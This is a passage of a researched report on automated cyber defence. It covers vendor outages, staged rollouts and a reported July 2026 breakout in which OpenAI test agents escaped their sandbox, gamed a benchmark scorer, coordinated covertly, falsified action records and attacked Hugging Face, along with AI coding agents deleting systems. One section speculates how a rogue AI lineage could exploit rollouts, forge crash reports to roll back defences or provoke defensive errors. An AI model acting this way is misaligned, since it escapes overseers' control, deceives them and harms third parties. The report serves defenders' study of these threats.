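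The faulty file concerned named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange messages and that attackers sometimes abuse. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), each pattern had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to read a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern with a specific criterion in that field, so the sensor read past the end of its list of values and Windows crashed.

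Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used a pattern that matched any value.
- The program that checks each file before release assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values.
- Four earlier patterns of the same type had worked on customers' machines, which made the company more confident about the next ones.

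CrowdStrike ran the first pattern of each type in a real sensor before release, but not later ones. A single test computer running the faulty pattern would probably have crashed within minutes.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted about 8.5 million crashed devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The crashes affected more than 110 times as many machines as the Slammer worm infected in 2003.

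Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. The sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malware that starts early. Affected computers therefore crashed at each restart, often before they could download a corrected file. Technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they needed its recovery key first.

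More than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the affected machines recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to stop an attack in progress, so testing it for another day would probably have done customers very little harm.

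### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up the sites and filtering out attacks. When the network fails, visitors can't reach the sites. One of Cloudflare's filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file listing the traits to look for, which Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes and sent to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

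Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to list many traits twice in the file it built. The servers had room for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software handling web traffic failed.

Servers running an older version of the software did not fail, but they gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as an obvious bot. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots therefore blocked human visitors too.

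An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. Staff needed almost three more hours to find the cause. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, also went down, by coincidence. Staff suspected a large attack. They restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

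The outage of 5 December began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare had added a firewall rule against the flaw on 2 December, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). Staff then began gradually rolling out an increase in how much of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the most that many React sites accept by default.

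An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool, so staff switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. They had used this switch before, but never on a rule of this type, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the older software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of its web traffic. The security change itself was staged and did no damage, but switching off the tool had seemed too minor to stage.

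### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and it now tests every new pattern. It sends pattern files to a small group of machines first and watches for crashes and surges in false alarms before sending them to more machines. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

Cloudflare had already released its software in stages, but did not do the same for configuration, the settings that control the software. Its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), acknowledges that instant worldwide changes are useful but rarely necessary. Cloudflare reported that by spring 2026 it was releasing most configuration changes gradually and automatically reversing them if errors rose. A server that can't read a new configuration file now keeps using the last good one. If there is none, it may let traffic through without a bot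 score.

During the outages, Cloudflare's own security tools also locked engineers out of systems they needed, and some customers could not log in to turn off Cloudflare's features. In response, the company built backup routes into 18 internal services and practiced using them with more than 200 staff.

### Faulty automation and rushed patches in 2026

The safety program itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes new software meant to remove customers' blocks of internet addresses at the customers' request, a job that staff had done by hand. A mistake in its query made it fetch all the blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and it started to delete them.

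In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and sites that used them became unreachable. An engineer then stopped it. At that pace it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw the rest of the list as well, so working through the blocks one after another protected three quarters of them. Repairing the damage took more than four hours. (Cloudflare gives the whole incident as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline shows about an hour less.)

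No AI agent was involved in that case. The most disputed outage that did involve one happened at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 and became public in 2026. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blames user error and calls the AI's involvement a coincidence. Both accounts may be right, since the agent chose to delete the environment but a person had given it permission to do so.

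In April 2026 an AI agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent was not defending a network, but an agent that repairs software or evicts intruders needs similar permissions, and nobody can intervene within nine seconds.

The closest match to the CrowdStrike case came in November 2026, when outages hit American banks and a government order temporarily grounded flights. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that technical staff were rushing to fix flaws found by AI and that some of the patches caused system failures. Officials had told organizations to patch two flaws in the web language PHP immediately or take their systems offline, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Members of Congress still want an independent account of the flight stoppage, so it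 is too early to say how much of the disruption came from hasty patches.

### Attackers who make a defense block the wrong thing

An attacker who can't get past a defense may be able to make it harm its owner. Systems that learn worm signatures, for instance, can be misled into blocking legitimate traffic as well as missing worms.

Chung and Mok named this an allergy attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). An attacker could first behave like a worm so that Autograph, an early signature generator, would treat its traffic as suspicious, then send many copies of a harmless request resembling those from real customers. If Autograph turned part of that request into a signature, it would block the customers. The attack would not require a flaw in the protected servers.

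Antivirus programs can cause similar damage on a single computer. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), changed known malicious files piece by piece and noted when commercial scanners stopped detecting them, which revealed the byte patterns the scanners relied on. An attacker can put such a pattern into a file that holds valuable data. For example, many email programs store a whole folder of messages in one file, so one message containing the pattern may lead the scanner to delete or quarantine the whole folder. An attacker who guesses passwords can also try to get the pattern into the log of failed logins, so that the scanner removes the evidence.

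In August 2015, Reuters' *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* reported a much larger alleged scheme. Two former Kaspersky employees said the Russian company had added malicious code to copies of common, harmless files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, the shared scanning service, so that rivals' products would flag the original files as well. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim of one itself.

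The allegation remains unproven, but the method is plausible. In 2010 Kaspersky openly labeled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal to show that other companies copied verdicts, and as many as 14 companies soon flagged them.

### When to block without asking

Suppose an alarm goes off, and p is the probability that it signals a real attack. Let W be the cost of a wrong block and L the extra loss from waiting until a person has checked. If software blocks at once, the defender pays W only when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If the defender waits, the expected cost is pL. Blocking at once is therefore cheaper when

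p > W/(W + L).

This also means that a rule does more good than harm as long as it blocks wrongly fewer than L/W times for each real attack it stops. If a wrongly isolated office computer costs $300 in lost work and a delay during a real intrusion costs $50,000, the limit is about 166 wrong blocks per real attack.

The calculation is less favorable when attacks are rare. The hypothetical hospital considered disconnecting any workstation that received a file as large as a model's weights. Suppose 100,000 large transfers take place in a year and ten of them belong to an intruder. If the rule catches 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless transfers, it produces nine real alarms and about 500 false ones, so p, the share of alarms that are real, is 1.8 percent. A wrong block also costs more in radiology than in an office, say $2,000 in canceled scans.

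| Situation | p | Threshold W/(W + L) | Block automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: W = $2,000, L = $50,000 | 1.8% | 3.8% | No |
| The rule flags 0.1% of harmless transfers | 8.3% | 3.8% | Yes |
| Intrusions are ten times as common | 15% | 3.8% | Yes |
| The rule pauses the transfer instead (W = $200) | 1.8% | 0.4% | Yes |
| A person can check within minutes (L = $5,000) | 1.8% | 29% | No |

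The hospital could gain as much from a gentler response as from a better detector. Faster triage also weakens the case for automatic blocking, because waiting then does less harm. During a known outbreak, though, the hospital might reasonably turn on a rule that it would normally leave off.

The formula treats each block as a separate mistake, but a faulty update affects every machine that receives it. W for the CrowdStrike file was therefore the cost of 8.5 million crashes at once.

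### What staged rollout costs

A staged rollout limits that shared risk but delays protection. Suppose an update goes to 1 percent of machines immediately, to 10 percent after one hour, to 50 percent after three hours and to all of them after six. The average machine waits about 4.3 hours. With this schedule, the faulty CrowdStrike file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million if the company had noticed within the first hour, and about 850,000 if it had taken 78 minutes, as it actually did.

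How much the delay matters depends on how fast the rest of the countermeasure cycle is. The table uses the formula for an opponent who answers each update, C/(A + C), with the four hours that the PaperCut attacker needed as A:

| Cycle without staging | Exposed share of time | Exposed share with staging |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 86% | 88% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 72% |
| 2.4 hours | 38% | 63% |

The hospital would hardly notice the extra 4.3 hours. A defender who had automated everything else would lose much of the benefit.

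Whether staging is worthwhile also depends on how many machines the attack would reach in the meantime. If one update in 1,000 crashes every machine and a crash does as much harm as a break-in, staging is worthwhile unless the attack takes over more than about one in 4,300 machines per hour. Few attacks spread through a security company's entire customer base that quickly, but they can inside a single infected network. The worm built by Guan and colleagues took over half its network in five days, about 18 times the threshold rate. A security company could therefore send an update first to customers who are already under attack and stage it for everyone else.

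Some actions are easy enough to reverse that they can skip the stages:

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Can it skip staging? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one transfer, or block one address for an hour | The block ends by itself | Yes |
| Isolate one machine but keep the defender's own connection to it | Minutes | Yes, up to a limit on how many |
| Lock one account | Minutes, once the owner calls | Yes, up to a limit on how many |
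| Change a firewall setting on every server | Seconds to minutes if staff know the cause, hours if they don't | Only if servers can fall back to the last working version |
| Send a new file to a sensor in the kernel | Days | No |
| Delete files or address records | Hours, or never without a backup | No |

A change's intended effect is a poor guide to its risk. The CrowdStrike file was meant only to collect data, and Cloudflare's December change was meant only to switch off a test tool, yet both caused outages. Before skipping a staged rollout, a defender has to consider what the change could break.

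### How a lineage could use the delay or provoke the mistake

A rogue AI lineage with a copy on one of the first machines to receive an update could start working around it immediately. If it needed four hours to produce a new variant, that variant would be ready two hours before the last half of the machines received the update. Cloudflare releases software to its own employees first and then to customers on its free plan. If new detection rules followed the same order, a lineage could see them early by opening a free account. Defenders could choose the first group at random, excluding new accounts.

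A rogue lineage could also exploit automatic rollback. If the first group has 1,000 machines and the software withdraws an update when 2 percent of them report a crash, a lineage that controlled 20 of those machines could get a working defense withdrawn by sending false crash reports. Requiring reports from many unrelated customers would make this harder, but it would also delay detection of a real fault that affected only one kind of customer.

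A lineage that controlled the file-transfer server could easily trigger the hospital's rule by sending a large, meaningless file to every workstation in radiology, and the hospital's own software would shut the department down. A limit of five disconnections per hour would prevent that, but the lineage could use up the limit on five unimportant computers and then copy itself to a sixth while the duty manager was deciding what to do. Disconnecting only the server that sent the files would stop both tricks, provided the hospital could manage without it for a few hours.

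A lineage could also profit from mistakes it did not cause. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's staff mistook their own fault for an attack. During a real attack, they could mistake an intruder's sabotage for a bad update and restore an older, weaker defense. Releasing many variants in a short time would also give defenders a reason to skip the stages that catch faulty updates.

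## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

OpenAI acted too slowly, whereas CrowdStrike and Cloudflare caused outages by acting too fast. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to AI agents in one of its tests and advised that the test could go on. Two weeks later, hundreds of agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. The attack is also the closest so far to a real test of the whole countermeasure cycle, because two companies had to detect, contain and clean up after agents that nobody was directing.

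### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must write a working attack on a particular software flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They escaped their isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software.

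The best account of what they did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at OpenAI without payment. The paper reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

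Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents had a slightly different goal, which was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. Neither goal involved surviving or spreading, which a rogue lineage would need to do.

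### Two defenders, two clocks

The table combines the times in OpenAI's report with the investigators' findings and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

| When (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the test continues |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the service and rebuilds it |
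| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt service |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, on another company's servers |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents read data from a Hugging Face production server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on such a server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest; the last recovered action is at 14:14 |
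| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

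The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, from the first data read to the last recovered action. Nearly half of the recovered actions, 7,677 of 17,613, fell on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that work together) less than 13 hours after running their first command. A response that began on Monday morning was therefore too late to prevent the worst of the attack.

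Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the time of the first alert. It lists a repair that now gets a serious alert to a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that alerts had been slow to reach responders on some days. The 19-hour delay at the Dutch institute DIVD may have had a similar cause.

OpenAI took much longer. Its agents had been on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July, and staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after it, so detection took up 98 percent of the total time. But during those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath the service they had compromised and created an administrator account. If OpenAI had stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, it would have prevented all three.

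OpenAI also responded badly to signs it had detected. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the staff correctly connected the alert to ExploitGym, but they made the wrong decision about it. Faster triage would only have led them to that decision sooner. An internal team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

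OpenAI now monitors the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing a test by mistake costs relatively little. For example, if it wasted $20,000 of computing time and a real breakout cost $2 million, pausing would save money on average whenever the chance of a real breakout exceeded 1 percent.

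This rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, since the staff already knew what the agents were doing and did not think it serious. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviors require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. This monitoring also requires access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have and no outside defender would have for a rogue lineage.

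### What AI did for Hugging Face

Hugging Face used language models both to detect the attack and to analyze it. One system separated real signals from everyday noise in security data, and revealed the intrusion by connecting several of those signals. Afterwards, analysis agents used the log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of days.

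No one timed a manual analysis for comparison, but the claim is plausible. At one minute per action, reading all 17,613 actions would take one person 294 hours, or a team of eight most of a working week.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not explain how staff checked the result. Wijk and colleagues were more open about their own analysis, in which they worked through some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read so much material in six days. If a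 similar analysis of the Hugging Face log missed 1 percent of the actions, it would miss 176, and any of those could have created a hidden account.

The analysis also didn't identify the attacker, and on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. It found out on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the server name, but if the two companies had shared their evidence on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents six days earlier.

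### When hosted models refuse

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside the company.

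Hugging Face does not argue against such safeguards, but it advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run in-house before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that defenders shouldn't assume their tools will accept real attack material.

Refusals are difficult for providers to get right because the same answer can help both attackers and defenders. An explanation of a malicious script helps its victim, but also a criminal who has found the script and wants to reuse it. If an open-weight model does the job nearly as well as a hosted one, a refusal hardly slows an attacker, and it hardly hinders a defender who has such a model ready. If the hosted models are much better, a refusal slows attackers more but also leaves defenders with a weaker tool in an emergency. GLM-5.2 itself can be useful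 to both sides, as Anthropic's self-copying tests showed.

Timing favors the attacker in either case, because an attacker can find out ahead of time which models cooperate, while a defender may find out in the middle of an incident. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to switch models. The hypothetical hospital had neither and would probably have gone back to reading logs by hand.

Providers could judge the customer instead of the request. A hospital's security team could prove its identity in advance and get looser safeguards, with all its requests recorded. That wouldn't help organizations that never enrolled, and it would make an enrolled team's account worth stealing. A provider could also allow only some kinds of help, such as explaining and sorting an attacker's commands but not improving them.

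There is little public evidence of change since July. Hugging Face said it was passing its experience on to the providers, which it did not name. OpenAI's plan of 26 August covers its research systems, monitoring, model training and incident response, but contains no measure for outside investigators whose requests its models refuse. The METR and Redwood team did use a hosted model on transcripts full of attack material, with about $400,000 of credits and higher usage limits from OpenAI, but the team had an agreement with the provider, which a company under attack on a Saturday night would not have.

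### Adaptation or persistence

The lockout of 13 July is the clearest case of a defender acting against the agents, and the agents did not adapt to it. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that noticed its effects. One found that its access had expired, considered getting a new credential and decided to wait. Another thought the errors came from an overloaded server and also waited. A third told the others that its credential was invalid and that this line of work could not continue.

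It was an easy test for Hugging Face, though. The agents that had coordinated the attack had stopped running a day and a half earlier. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, so they had little reason to fight for access. The investigation also ends on 13 July, so it would not cover any later attempt to return.

The agents did better against OpenAI's repair of 6 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route that agents had used, and wiped the messages they had left. By 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. OpenAI had paused its cyber tests for much of that time. The earliest transcripts in the investigators' collection start at about 21:00 on 7 July, three hours before the agents regained access.

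The adaptation time, A, is thus roughly three to 47 hours. OpenAI's next countermeasure came 11.7 days after the breakthrough, which gives the countermeasure time, C. If the opponent answers each countermeasure, OpenAI would be exposed for C/(A + C) of the time, or between 86 and 99 percent. If its new one-hour target covered the whole cycle, the share would fall to between 2 and 24 percent. Both ranges are based on a single repair, and the target counts only from the moment a monitor notices something.

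The agents may not have been responding to the repair. New agents may have searched the rebuilt service and found a flaw that had been there all along, as the laboratory worm's copies did when they made fresh attempts at a machine. However, some of the change did carry over through training. OpenAI had trained its research model during weeks when agents were already using the service in unintended ways, and its later review found that such probing became more common as training went on. A rogue lineage could inherit habits this way only if it could retrain its own model.

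Later agents could use what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity in storage and used them to regain administrator access. The shared passwords behind the laboratory worm's second wave had the same effect.

The message board also spread discoveries quickly. Soon after the first data read on 11 July, an agent posted a method that others could repeat, and about seven hours later hundreds had switched to the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. If each agent could pass a discovery only to one new copy per generation, reaching 500 agents would take nine generations. That is about eight hours at the fastest laboratory rate of 54 minutes per generation, and more than 12 days at the slower rate of 33 hours. With a shared board, even a lineage that copies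 itself slowly could adapt fast. But the board was a weak point, because OpenAI could disable it centrally. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

### Stopping agents at their source

The attack's biggest setback was probably an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended them, because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. The timing fits independent evidence from a security company that tracked two public repositories where agents were storing stolen files and tools. The last upload it recorded came at 01:38, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article.

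Ending the runs worked so well because every agent depended on OpenAI's computers. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, but the models directing them stayed at OpenAI. No published account describes an agent copying its model elsewhere or paying for its own computing power, as the self-hosted copies in the laboratory tests would have to do outside the laboratory. New agents appeared only when OpenAI launched more runs, as it did on 10 and 11 July.

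OpenAI needed days to be sure that everything had stopped, even though it owned the machines and, unlike the police in the Emotet and Lumma operations, needed no warrant or cooperation from a foreign host. It began ending the test on 19 July and had blocked new launches by the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of research models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still running. OpenAI had no single control that could halt a whole category of tests and is now building one.

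If the 700 agents had been self-sustaining copies on 700 stolen machines, Hugging Face's lockout would have protected only Hugging Face, and nobody could have shut down all the copies at once. The copies would also have had reasons to hide from defenders. In July, the agents that tried to falsify records of their own actions did so to fool the scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain such falsified entries. The ones investigators found were small and obvious, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

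Other features of the case may exaggerate the danger. The agents ran on unusually persistent models with reduced safeguards, used OpenAI's computing power, and had budgets that let some run for days. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents given the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. But anyone running a stolen or open-weight model could leave out those protections.

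## Contests between attacking and defending machines

Hugging Face locked the attacking agents out once, and they did not fight to get back in. A more determined opponent would have started a coevolution, with each side repeatedly changing in response to the other. Researchers study this in contests and simulations, where they can count each side's wins. Of the experiments described here, only the oldest let both sides respond to each other over many rounds.

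### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven computer systems in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge attacked one another's software and defended their own for 96 rounds, without human help. Each system ran its own copies of the same small network programs, called services, which contained planted flaws. A system could replace a service with a repaired version, and it could attack its rivals' copies by crashing them in a controlled way or reading secret data from them. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge nine years later, no opponent attacked the patches.

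Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. In each round, a service earned

availability × security × evaluation.

Each service's score was the product of availability, security and evaluation, so a secure service that didn't run earned nothing. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repaired service failed its tests or used over 5 percent more memory or computing time than the original. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival attacked the service successfully. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system had attacked successfully.

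Replacing a service took it offline for one round, so it scored zero for that round. Rivals could also download the new version and look for remaining flaws. Replacing a service that nobody attacked lost two points and gained nothing. If a rival had a working attack, the original earned one point a round and a good repair earned two. The repair then raised the total score if the service stayed in the contest for at least three rounds, including the one offline.

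Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services. A system that replaced every service at the start would have lost two points on each. One that waited for a successful attack would have lost two points plus one for every round under attack, but only on those 20. Waiting would therefore have lost fewer points unless attacks lasted more than about six rounds before the repair. Price and colleagues also conclude that repairing only after an attack would have scored higher. Replacing every service at the start would be better in a contest where most services came under attack.

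Some contestants played differently. One replaced all but three of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. Another waited for attacks but never replaced the same service twice, even when the repaired version had stopped working. Its builders had removed the code for handling that case at the last minute.

### What the winner's patching showed

The winner was Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure. DARPA (2016) reported that it was the first machine invited to the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference. Price and colleagues don't name the teams, so we can't tell from their account which patching strategy Mayhem used. Brumley (2018), who works at ForAllSecure, writes that builders had to teach their systems to leave a flaw unpatched if the patch slowed the program or broke a function. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* makes the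 same point with a joke: if uptime did not matter, you could secure a computer by cutting its network cable.

Xandra ranked first in security and second in availability but finished second overall, according to Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues in *Xandra*.

Inaction would also have done surprisingly well. A blogger, fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, rescored the contest from DARPA's raw data:

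| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| A system that did nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechaphish (third place) | 254,452 |
| Perfect score | 568,800 |

Mayhem beat the hypothetical idle system by 4.5 percent. It earned that whole margin between the eighth and thirtieth rounds, and over the last 58 rounds it scored slightly less than the idle system would have. It did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because its data arrived too late. The comparison somewhat overstates the idle system's score, since some attacks that failed against repaired services might have worked on the originals.

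The same data show that the attackers never held a lasting lead. In an average round, attackers succeeded against about 18 percent of the services in play. The number of services successfully attacked peaked at seven of 15 in the 24th round, fell to zero by the 39th, and then stayed between one and four. But the organizers kept adding new services and retiring old ones, so the decline does not prove that the defenders had caught up.

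Some of the most effective moves were tricks. One team added a fake flaw to most of its repaired services. The flaw was reachable in rivals' analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware, so several opponents wasted attacks on it. A defender who plants decoys can lengthen the attacker's adaptation time A without recognizing any attacks. After scoring, another team's attacks put the victim's computer into an endless loop, which also slowed its other services.

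### Twenty-three games between AI agents

Language models played a similar game in 2025. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Each team consisted of one attacking and one defending agent, and all of them used Claude Sonnet 4. With two teams per match, there were 46 results for each role:

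| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the attacker never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers gained access, but this advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep the service running. Repairs often seem to have disrupted the service. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that patched nothing. The defending agents tended to change settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

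The stricter measures are hard on the defender, though. In the last two rows, a team that kept its service running and was never broken into still counts as a failure if it patched nothing. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72 percent), and that figure would matter more than the 15.2 percent to someone mainly worried about a rogue lineage entering the network. But the attackers had only 15 minutes, and they would probably have broken into more machines in longer matches.

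The design also favored the defenders, who began with full administrator access to their machine, while the attackers had only its network address. That is realistic, since an owner has the password, but the results don't show whether the model was better at defense or had the easier starting position.

The sample is too small to show that the two sides were equal. The attackers succeeded 28 percent of the time, and with 46 results per role, a test like this would usually detect a difference only if the defenders succeeded more than about 57 percent of the time or less than about 7 percent. For defenders who kept the service running, the results are compatible with attackers being anywhere from 14 percentage points behind to 22 points ahead.

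The 46 results aren't fully independent either. In 16 of the 23 matches, both teams patched something or neither did, whereas independent teams would have agreed in about 12. The machine evidently affected the results, so the study contains less information than 46 independent results would. Balassone and colleagues also did not randomize the order in which they set up the teams. The second team won nine of the 11 matches that had a winner, although both teams used the same model.

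People also redirected agents that had strayed from their task, so the matches were not fully automatic. Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested. The study is useful mainly as a warning against counting patches without checking whether the service still works.

### Programs evolved against their ancestors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. Two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others while it keeps running. A program can overwrite its rivals' code or its own. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

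In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. The model GPT-4.1 mini proposed changes, and a simulator kept the versions that fought best. The evolved programs collectively beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human-written ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent, because most were specialized to beat one opponent.

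The model then worked in rounds, each time evolving a new program that had to do well against its predecessors. Over 96 separate runs, the later programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. One of the best programs beat or tied 84.5 percent of these opponents.

When the model trained each program against only the previous winner, the programs often formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Training against up to ten predecessors reduced the number of these cycles by 77 percent. Similarly, a defender who tests every new rule against all the old attacks should be less likely to reopen one hole while closing another. A lineage that kept copies of old detectors would get the same benefit.

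Programs from different runs also came to perform more alike against opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. If malware evolved this way, a detector based on behavior might cover several lineages, whereas one based on particular code would have to track each separately. But the convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

This experiment had no separate attackers and defenders, so neither side could keep a lead. Every program did both, and the model searched for ways to beat its ancestors, which stayed frozen. Unlike a real defender, the ancestors could not respond to the newest program.

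### Defenses that revise themselves after failures

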